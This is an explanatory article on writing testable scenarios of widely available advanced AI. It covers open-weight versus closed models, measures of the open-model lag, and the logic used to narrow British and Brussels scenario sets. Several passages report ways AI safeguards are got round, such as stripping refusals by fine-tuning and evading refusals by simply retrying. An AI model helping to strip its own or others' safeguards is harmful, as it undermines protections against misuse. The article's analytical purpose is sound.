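# How to build testable scenarios of a world where advanced AI is widely available

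## What a scenario is, and what makes one testable

A scenario is an account of one possible future whose events follow from stated conditions. Its writer need not think that future is likely. Armies, oil companies and governments have written scenarios since the mid-twentieth century to think through wars, price shocks and new technologies they could not predict. Since 2025, several groups have written them about artificial intelligence. Some describe a society in which almost anyone can download a powerful AI system or use one cheaply, and how that would affect jobs, security, science and public institutions.

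Specialists have never agreed on a definition of a scenario. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) trace complaints about this to a 1991 remark that few techniques in the study of the future had caused so much confusion. The definition above is fairly strict. It requires stated conditions because a reader cannot check a story about the future that leaves them out.

### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

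The AI systems in these scenarios are models, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets those numbers by training the model on huge amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer may keep the training data and much of the source code private, as the glossary to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) notes. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all.

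The difference matters most after release. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, which is no longer possible once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly, but they can also remove its safeguards with a little further training ("fine-tuning"). A frontier model can be open-weight or closed. A closed model can also be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, so "widely available" needs its own definition.

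### Scenario, forecast, recommendation

Take three invented sentences about open-weight AI.

- Scenario: "In 2028 open-weight models become good enough for most office work, businesses stop paying for closed ones, and the companies that build closed models lose half their market value."
- Forecast: "There is a 25 per cent probability that an open-weight model will hold first place on a named public ranking on 31 December 2028."
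- Recommended future: "By 2030 every public hospital should run open-weight models on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building."

A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event by a stated date. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes Eric Jantsch's 1967 definition, which also required a relatively high level of confidence. Forecasters today will give an event a probability of only 3 per cent. Stating a probability makes their work checkable, because over many forecasts at 25 per cent, about a quarter of the events should happen. Unlike a forecast, the hospital sentence can't be shown false by any event in 2030, though people can dispute its cost or its wisdom.

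The scenario sentence states what leads to what, without saying how likely it is or whether it should happen. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers write in the Harvard Business Review (2013) that American planners came to attach likelihoods to their scenarios and French planners concentrated on what ought to happen, while the planners at Shell avoided both and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

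In practice, people mix the three, sometimes on purpose. The Government Office for Science recommends an exercise called backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. This is fine as long as everyone remembers which sentences describe what could happen and which describe what the officials want.

### Why planners wanted several futures

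Scenario work began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn started telling short stories about how hostile states might use nuclear weapons. Kahn was a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. According to Art Kleiner's history *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, the writer Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's friends in the film industry, suggested calling the stories scenarios.

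Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute. The institute's *The use of scenarios* defines a scenario as an attempt to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, including branching points where someone's choice affects what happens next. The institute listed seven advantages of writing scenarios, two of which concern bad habits of thought. People carry the present over into the future even when they know it will be different, and considering a range of possibilities weakens that habit. Analysts who stay abstract can also skip the awkward details of how a crisis would unfold, but they have to work through those details when they narrate one.

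Critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. The Hudson Institute replied that nobody was using them to predict, and that an unrealistic scenario was a fault in that scenario, not in the method. This reply is reasonable, but it requires some way to tell bad scenarios from good ones. The institute proposed plausibility as the test, then warned analysts not to consider only the most plausible cases, because events that nobody would have believed beforehand keep happening.

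The business version of the scenario came from Royal Dutch/Shell. Its planning system of 1965 looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who ran the planning team behind the company's scenarios, argued against single forecasts in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right, since tomorrow usually resembles today, but fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. He cited five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, when in fact it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

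Wack's first four scenarios, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open up its oil market. They disappointed him because they led to obvious strategies that contradicted each other, and managers could not use them. It helped more to work out what each of the main actors would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to run down, so Iran would gain by charging more and perhaps pumping less. Saudi Arabia would earn more from high output than it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that much of what looked uncertain was already settled, and that a disruption of the oil supply was coming whatever else happened. His team presented this conclusion to Shell's top management in September 1972, a year before the oil embargo.

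Shell's story has made the method look good ever since, but much of that story comes from Shell's own people. Jenny Andersson's history, *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), proposes that the company also used its scenarios strategically, to answer arguments about oil from the exporters' cartel OPEC and from the Club of Rome. It helps to ask what the author of any scenario, about oil or AI, wants people to believe.

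The layout that had not worked for Wack in France became the usual one. Planners list the factors at work, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain, and draw them as axes, which gives four quadrants and a story for each. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends the grid for its speed and for checking that a policy works in a range of environments. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that even planners of the same school interpret it in significantly different ways. Roth and colleagues (2024), in *n factorial scenarios*, object that it reduces a long list of uncertain factors to two. For AI that is a serious loss, because a grid of capability against openness, for example, leaves out whether defenders keep up with attackers.

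Considering several futures is still worthwhile despite these complaints. A government that plans around a single prediction, such as closed models staying far ahead of open-weight ones, doesn't know how its policy would fare if that prediction were wrong.

### What detail costs

The Government Office for Science defines scenarios in its glossary as "compelling stories", and stories compel through particulars. A reader shrugs at "AI disrupts the economy" and sits up at a stock market correction in 2028 with named causes. Yet every particular is one more thing that has to happen. For any two events A and B,

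P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the second factor cannot exceed 1, adding B can never make the story more probable than A was alone. Ten events, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, all occur with a probability of about 35 per cent. With twenty such events the figure is 12 per cent. Readers' intuitions tend to run the other way, and a detailed story feels more believable than a bare one.

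Wack used the same arithmetic at Shell. Many managers there expected business as usual without spelling out what it would require. His team wrote out the requirements in full, which showed how unlikely they were, and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. Oil companies would have to make huge finds, the producing countries would have to pump at the consumers' convenience, and supply would have to continue without interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity. For the first miracle, Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough, and thought success in all of them at once very unlikely. If the chances for three provinces were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent.

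Scenarios should still be specific. Having later events follow from earlier ones pushes the conditional probabilities up towards 1, which limits how much each added detail lowers the probability of the whole scenario. Readers can also judge the parts of a scenario separately. Shell's 1972 scenarios placed the oil disruption in 1975, when an oil price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Most people have called the scenarios a success because the mechanism was right. Someone who had bet on the date would disagree, and nobody had written down beforehand whether the mechanism or the date mattered.

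### The main cases

Four pieces of work supply most of the examples from here on.

- Open Frontier is one of five scenarios for 2030 that the Government Office for Science published on 15 June 2026 for policymakers across the British government.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which the Brussels think tank published in July 2025, offers policymakers five scenarios with two endings each.
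- AI Pathways is the work of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, which published it in 2025 for researchers, funders and policymakers looking for alternatives to a race towards ever more general AI.
- AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 for a general readership, is a dated story of AI overtaking human ability.

The British authors chose not to estimate how likely their scenarios were, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered their story as a best guess, which makes it close to a forecast.

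### Four requirements

For events to bear on a scenario at all, its author has to supply four things.

A testable scenario needs conditions defined clearly enough that two readers looking at the same world would agree on whether it has come true. "Powerful AI is widely available" is too vague for that. The Government Office for Science gives its Open Frontier scenario the top score, 5 out of 5, for distribution and access, and describes that end of the scale as a world where open and closed models are "similarly capable". In the scenario's narrative, it writes that the gap has "narrowed significantly" but gives no figure. Another scenario in the same set, Transformation Economy, has open-weight systems trailing the frontier by around 18 months, a gap that someone could measure.

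The author should also state each step in the scenario's causal chain. Open Frontier does this well when it describes the economy. In that scenario, closed models are unnecessary for most purposes and a shortage of computing power limits their use, so businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models. As a result, the valuations of frontier developers fall in 2028 and set off a wider correction. Any one of these steps could prove wrong even if the others are right.

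The security outcome in the same scenario is harder to interpret. Attackers generally outpace defenders in Open Frontier, while defenders generally keep pace in Slow Burn, a neighbouring scenario with the same capability score. The authors give reasons for this, such as users being able to strip the safeguards from open models, but they also set security separately for each scenario, as one of six factors. It is therefore unclear how much of the insecurity follows from openness and how much was assumed at the start. Anyone quoting Open Frontier as evidence that open models cause insecurity should settle that first. An author can prevent the confusion by marking which statements are assumptions and which are consequences.

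A testable scenario also needs dated, observable events. "Trust in digital news erodes", an event in the Centre for Future Generations' ending Decentralised mayhem, is hard to test because it has only a loose date, late 2027 to early 2028, and no agreed measure. Other events in the same ending are easier to test. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protections against malicious fine-tuning on a leading open-weight model. By mid-2028 the United States, the European Union and China have all banned open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps developers use to measure the size of a training run). Readers can test this by checking whether the three legislatures have passed such laws.

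Finally, the author should write down in advance what would count against the scenario. Open Frontier has no such statement. The Government Office for Science says the real future will include elements of all five of its scenarios, a claim that hardly any event could contradict. It rightly tells officials to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure, but it leaves them to find the answers.

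A scenario can fail because its condition is never met, or because the condition is met but the predicted consequences don't follow. Anyone testing a scenario has to distinguish the two. If the gap between open and closed models widens through 2028, the condition for Open Frontier has not been met, and we still don't know whether its economics were sound. If the gap closes and businesses switch to open models, but the valuations of frontier developers keep climbing, the condition has been met and the predicted consequences have not followed. In that case, anyone who planned around a crash has reason to reconsider.

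Government action makes scenarios harder to score. The British scenarios assume no policy response from the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. If new UK rules prevent a wave of cyberattacks that one scenario describes, the absence of attacks is not evidence against the scenario's reasoning, and a fair judge has to note the new rules before marking the scenario wrong.

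## Defining how widely available the AI is

"Widely available" covers at least five conditions, and a scenario can meet some of them without the others. Someone must publish the weights. Users need affordable hardware that can run the model. If the scenario involves uses that the developer tried to prevent, users must be able to remove the safeguards. They also need the skills and data to get useful work out of the model. The law must permit the use, or at least fail to stop it.

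Events in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can be available in one sense but not another. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled a very large model called Kimi K3 on 17 July. Three days later, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download the model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts how, a month earlier, the White House had put export controls on two closed models from the American developer Anthropic, Fable and Mythos. The controls applied to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because compliance was too complex.

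### A measure for each condition

It is easy to check whether weights have been published, but the condition also has to name a level of capability, because published models vary so much. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. The condition could be, for example, that by a given date anyone can download, without the developer's approval, a model that scores at least a given number on a named index.

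A scenario needs to state both the cost of running a private copy of the model and the cost of completing a named task through a company that hosts it.

A scenario could measure safeguards by how many dollars and working hours a competent engineer needs to get a model's refusals below 5 per cent on a fixed list of forbidden requests, without much loss on ordinary tests. A model's refusal rate at release is a poor substitute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. CAISI calls such results a lower bound on misuse, since anyone with the weights can also strip out the refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading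 Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, just by trying again.

Skills are harder to measure. The best test would be a trial that gives people with a stated background a stated task, lets half of them use the model, and compares how many in each group finish. Running a model well also takes skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. It also had to reproduce some of Z.ai's published results to rule out mistakes in its own set-up. A small business that downloads the same weights is unlikely to take that much care, and it may lack usable records for adapting the model to its work.

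A scenario should list legal permission separately for publishing a model, hosting it and using it, with a country and a date for each. It should also specify whether anyone can enforce the rules. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

### Downloading a model and running it

The gap between how many people can download a model's weights and how many can run it is widest for the largest models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, with strong claims about its ability to find and exploit security flaws, some commentators warned of what would happen once an open-weight equivalent appeared. Nathan Lambert responded in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He guessed that Mythos had around 8 trillion parameters, against about 1 trillion for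 the largest open-weight models of the time. Running a model that size would take on the order of a hundred Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow.

Lambert warned readers not to treat his numbers as ground truth. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* guesses that the model has 10 trillion parameters, but expects newer chips to cut its running cost considerably by the end of 2026. At Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day, most individuals couldn't afford to run the model, but companies, states and well-funded criminals could. Someone who needs it for only a week could rent the chips, for a total of $70,000.

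Most users wouldn't run their own copy of an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, a hosting company can load them onto its machines and spread the cost over thousands of customers. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far through the attack. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

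The relevant price depends on what the scenario is about. For an office that wants its invoices processed, it is the hosted price. A criminal may have to pay for a private copy, because a host can watch its customers and cut them off. Using the hosted price for businesses and then assuming that every criminal has the same access confuses the two prices.

The cost of a private copy would matter much less if the model ran on a home computer. The best-known estimate of how long home computers take to catch up with frontier AI is by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises their August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. If that held for Mythos, a model running on a home computer with a good graphics card would match it by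 about April 2027.

That date is an extrapolation, and it refers to a smaller, newer model with similar scores on the tests in question, not to Mythos itself. The smaller model might still be worse at long or unfamiliar work. The estimate also predates the models of 2026. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in summer 2026 on data-centre chips more advanced than the H100. A scenario should therefore give one date for when people can download a model with a given capability and a later date for when they can run one at home.

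### Two published definitions

The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions. The condition "powerful open-weight models" is true if at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations has publicly available weights. The think tank included it because it expected such models to make large-scale misuse far more likely and to limit any one developer's lead.

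Readers can check this definition, at least roughly, because outsiders can often estimate how much computation went into an open-weight model. But computation is a poor guide to capability. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the group's capabilities index, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released six months earlier, scores 147.4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but if it is even close, Kimi K2.5 matched a recent closed model with about a hundredth of the computation. Kimi K2.5 would still have fallen short of the Centre's definition by a factor of about 170. Open-weight models could therefore transform an economy without ever meeting the definition.

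The definition also leaves out everything that happens after publication. It would count a model so large that only a few organisations could run it, but not a slightly smaller one that ran on every laptop. The Centre's separate condition on guardrails against misuse covers only closed models and biological design tools, so none of the nine conditions records how easily someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

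The Government Office for Science uses a scale from 1 to 5. At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and restricted releases limit the public's access. At 5, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open and closed models are similarly capable, and everyone can afford and access frontier systems.

The scale includes price, which the Centre's definition omits, but it combines three different things in one score. Suppose that two American companies make the most advanced models, open models are a year behind, and both companies sell access to their best model for a few pounds a month. That world would score 1 for competition and openness and 5 for affordability. An overall score of 3 would describe none of the three accurately, and a world that was middling in every respect would get the same score.

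The scale has no wording for 2, 3 or 4 either. Slow Burn scores 3, and its description of the gap between open and closed models differs from Open Frontier's only by the word "significantly". Open Frontier doesn't fully fit the description of a 5, because its shortage of computing power limits the use of closed models. The scores are also relative to what the authors thought plausible for 2030, so a 5 in this edition may not mean the same as a 5 in the next. The wording doesn't mention skills or the law.

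Both definitions would improve if they used the open-weight lag, the time from when a capability first appears in a closed model to when it first appears in an open-weight one. Several organisations now measure it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The most cited estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

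To calculate the 2026 lag, Epoch found the open-weight model with the highest score so far on each day. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data. It treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. This test is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. This difference is larger than the change between the two periods, so these figures are weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

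Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger. Similarly, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Some public mathematics tests can no longer show a gap because GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models all score above 95 per cent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against using one set of benchmarks for all of history, because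 every benchmark is a product of its era.

Another problem is that developers don't release everything they have. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, so if a company keeps its best model to itself for six months, the measured lag leaves out those six months. In a scenario where closed developers become more secretive, the real lag could be long even if the measured lag is short.

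The lag also varies with the skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. AISI tested the same model on 70 short cyber tasks and found it comparable to closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

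Later tests suggest that they didn't repeat it quickly. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open models also trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, in a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

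The newest estimates seem to contradict each other. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, could grow to nine months. Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs (distillation). As evidence that the gap was growing, the article cites another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the leading closed model scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But on 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same Kimi model only 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

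The nine-month figure is a guess about the possible effect of restrictions, while Raschka measured how long open models had taken to reach scores that closed models already had. But open models can also be 93 days behind and still score much lower, if the frontier has advanced a lot in that time.

### The lag and the speed of progress

Call the capability of the best closed model at time *t* F(*t*), and the lag L. The capability of the best open-weight model is then

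O(*t*) = F(*t* − L).

If the frontier rises at a steady rate of *r* points a year, the gap between the two is

F(*t*) − F(*t* − L) = *r* × L.

Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If progress were three times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 15 points, roughly the difference between the leading closed models of May 2025 and those of April 2026.

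| Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 15 points |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 12 months | 15 points | 45 points |

The formula also helps to choose between Epoch's two estimates for 2026. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, which at 15 points a year is a lag of just over six months. That is closer to the estimate from the stricter test than to the headline figure of four months, which counts near-ties as catching up. Six months is therefore the better starting point for calculating gaps in capability.

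Open models can be further behind closed ones and still be more capable. Suppose the best closed model scores 160 at the start of a year and open models stay four months behind. If scores rise 15 points a year, the best closed model ends the year at 175 and the best open model at 170. If they rise 45 points a year, the two end at 205 and 190. The open model is then three times as far behind, but it still scores 15 points higher than the best closed model in the slower scenario. The open model's score matters most if the scenario is about what a lone user can do, while the gap matters more if it is about whether businesses will pay for closed models or whether defenders with early access can stay ahead. Critics and defenders of AI 2027 disagree about whether a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant, and the answer depends partly on whether they mean the open model's score or the gap.

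The same arithmetic applies to Open Frontier, where progress slows after 2028. A slowdown would narrow the gap even if open developers got no quicker at catching up. If the frontier moved at half the speed, the gap would halve, and if it stopped, open models would draw level once the lag had passed. Slow Burn has the same slowdown but a lower score for access, so the Government Office for Science must intend something more for Open Frontier, perhaps a shorter lag. The cause of a narrow gap matters for planning. If the lag has shortened, open models will stay close when progress picks up again, but if only the frontier has slowed, the gap will reopen.

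## Choosing a consistent set of conditions

Assuming that open-weight models will be close behind closed ones in 2030 implies something about the speed of progress, and probably about security and regulation too. Some combinations of conditions are contradictory, and many more are hard to believe. There are always too many combinations to write a story about each.

Morphological analysis is a way to sort through combinations of conditions. The analyst lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible values and writes out every combination. The numbers of values multiply, so three factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and ten such factors give 1,024. The analyst then strikes out combinations that contradict themselves, seem implausible or aren't needed by readers. Logic can settle whether a combination contradicts itself, but the other two reasons depend on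 judgement, so readers need to know what the analyst removed and why.

### How the British government arrived at five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose future value is unknown. They were how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how governments get on with each other. For each one, the team described two extremes that seemed plausible for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

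The team then tested each extreme against those of the other factors and removed implausible or incoherent combinations. Thirteen futures remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, leaving out eight that were also coherent. The vote therefore doesn't show which futures are most likely.

For the 2026 edition, the office kept these factors but separated job displacement from adoption, because how widely businesses use AI is separate from how many people it puts out of work. It also updated the two extremes of each factor, which mark the ends of a scale from 1 to 5. Six factors with five values each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to check by hand. The office says it used the same method as before but gives no new count of what it considered and rejected. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones, and Augmented Growth is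 new.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for security means fewer and milder malfunctions and abuses, while a high score for displacement means that AI replaces more workers. A 1 for capability is less modest than it looks, since AI in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier writes nearly all code by 2030. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, not a 3.)

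Open Frontier and Slow Burn have the same capability score but differ on the other five. Open Frontier has wider access, worse security, more adoption, more displacement and slightly less international cooperation, so comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of access. To do that, the office would have had to change only the access score and work out what followed.

Open Frontier's closest predecessor in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) was AI "Wild West", which had a capability score of 3. In 2026, the office lowered the score to 1 so that the scenario would show progress slowing down.

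The scenarios deliberately leave out any response by the UK government, but other governments act in them. In Open Frontier, for example, export controls help keep computing power scarce. The Government Office for Science doesn't give the scenarios probabilities because, it argues, nobody can resolve uncertainty this deep by calculating them. That is defensible, but it means an official can't tell from the set whether Open Frontier deserves half of a department's planning time or a twentieth. The official would also be wrong to assume that each of the five scenarios has a one-in-five chance.

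### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine. It wanted factors that were as causally independent as possible and that would change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. It dropped the security of AI companies against theft, for example, because theft matters mostly by making powerful open models more likely. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This makes causes easier to tell from effects than in the British set, where job displacement has its own score.

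Each of the nine conditions is either true or false:

- AI agents can reliably do common tasks from low-paid to average-paid office jobs.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold ("automated research" below).
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers know how to align AI systems with their own goals, even systems too capable for people to judge.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
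- One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors.
- Powerful open-weight models are available.
- The American and Chinese governments are in an escalating AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

Nine such conditions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre then struck out every combination that included any of the following.

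- **No automated research and no solution to alignment.** The Centre considered alignment a less pressing problem if AI can't speed up its own development.
- **A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement.** The Centre assumed that these could not all be true while private companies lead the field.
- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The Centre considered this possible but less relevant to policy.
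- **An arms race without automated research.** The Centre doubted that AI would become such a high security priority without the gains from automation.

The Centre's published rules contain two slips. The Centre writes that it left out open models *without* misuse, but the notation next to this ("guardrails against misuse = 0") would remove the cases *with* misuse. The wording fits the Centre's reasons, so it is the version to follow. The Centre also describes a narrow American lead as at least a year, but defines it as less than a year. Neither slip changes the number of combinations left.

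To find that number, group the conditions that the rules connect.

| Conditions | Combinations before | Combinations after |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, guardrails | 4 | 3 |
| Front-runner, American lead, agreement | 8 | 7 |
| Automated research, alignment, arms race | 8 | 5 |
| Useful agents | 2 | 2 |
| All nine | 512 | 210 |

The group covering automated research, alignment and an arms race has five possible combinations. If research is automated, alignment can be solved or unsolved and there may or may not be an arms race, which makes four. If research isn't automated, the rules allow only one, with alignment solved and no arms race. The groups don't affect each other, so the total is 3 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 210 combinations.

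Working through the rules like this also shows which worlds they exclude by accident. Unless there is an international agreement, the Centre's rule excludes any world with both a clear front-runner and an American developer "less than a year ahead" of its Chinese rival. Read literally, that phrase includes an American developer that is behind, so the rule would exclude a world where a Chinese company leads by two years. The Centre was presumably thinking of an American front-runner, for whom the two conditions do conflict.

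The 210 combinations were still far too many, so the Centre for Future Generations grouped them by similarity into about ten clusters, drafted a story for each and took comments from 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry. Some comments led to changes. For example, the Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but after hearing from the experts it added an ending in which the race settles into a long stand-off. It also rewrote an ending after the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released competitive open-weight models. The Centre acknowledges that the final scenarios went beyond what the elimination produced and that others may not be able to repeat the procedure.

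### Open models without a catastrophe

For readers interested in open-weight AI, the most important exclusion is the case of open models without large-scale misuse. The Centre said it left this case out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

Without that rule, 280 combinations would remain. Powerful open models would appear in 140 of them, half with large-scale misuse and half without. With the rule, they appear in 70 of 210, and all 70 involve large-scale misuse. These counts aren't probabilities, because nobody has said that the combinations are equally likely. But they show that the link between open models and large-scale misuse in the remaining set comes from the rule, not from evidence.

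The Centre also sets a high bar for large-scale misuse, which it defines as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage, or a change of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes. Suppose that criminals using open models did $50 billion of damage while hospitals and small businesses saved large sums on software. That world would count as one without large-scale misuse, so the rule would exclude it. The rule therefore excludes a wide range of futures, including some harmful ones.

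The Centre uses its guardrails condition to represent the absence of misuse in general, but the condition covers only closed models and biological design tools. If developers protect their closed models well and criminals use open ones instead, it is unclear whether the condition is true.

The Centre's reasons are good ones for an exercise meant to warn people. Policymakers have little time and wouldn't read a set of 20 scenarios. They also need a plan for a wave of AI-enabled attacks more than a plan for a year in which nothing terrible happens.

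The reasons are much weaker if the policymaker is deciding whether to restrict open models. Suppose a ministry tests a ban on publishing powerful models against the surviving combinations. Every combination that includes such models also includes large-scale misuse, so the ban always has a disaster to prevent. The drawbacks of a ban are clearest in worlds where open models do a lot of good and no catastrophic harm, but the Centre has removed those. The ministry would therefore be testing the ban only where it is most likely to look worthwhile.

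The finished stories are more balanced than the rule suggests. The full text is in Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*. In their ending A Bright Winter, open models keep prices low, large organisations defend themselves well and AI feels "truly democratised" by 2029. But progress has stalled in that world, and many of the open models are older or smaller ones. In most of the other stories, open models either do great harm or disappear:

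- In Decentralised Mayhem they set off a wave of cyberattacks, and governments respond with a ban.
- In Big AI, worries about liability and pressure from investors lead developers to keep their best models closed.
- In Diplomacy, the United States and China agree to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.
- In Arms Race, Chinese companies stop publishing weights when they join a state project.

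### Very capable AI in everyone's hands

Neither project has a scenario in which everyone gets access to AI far beyond today's best at about the same time as its developers. In the British set, the scenario with the widest access has the lowest capability score, and the one with the highest capability score has an access score of only 2. No scenario scores above 3 on both.

The Government Office for Science argues that very capable AI would probably come from a few leading companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, and that these companies would then control who could use it. Slower progress, it argues, would give open developers time to catch up. In Take-Off, companies also stop releasing open-weight models to protect their secrets and prevent misuse.

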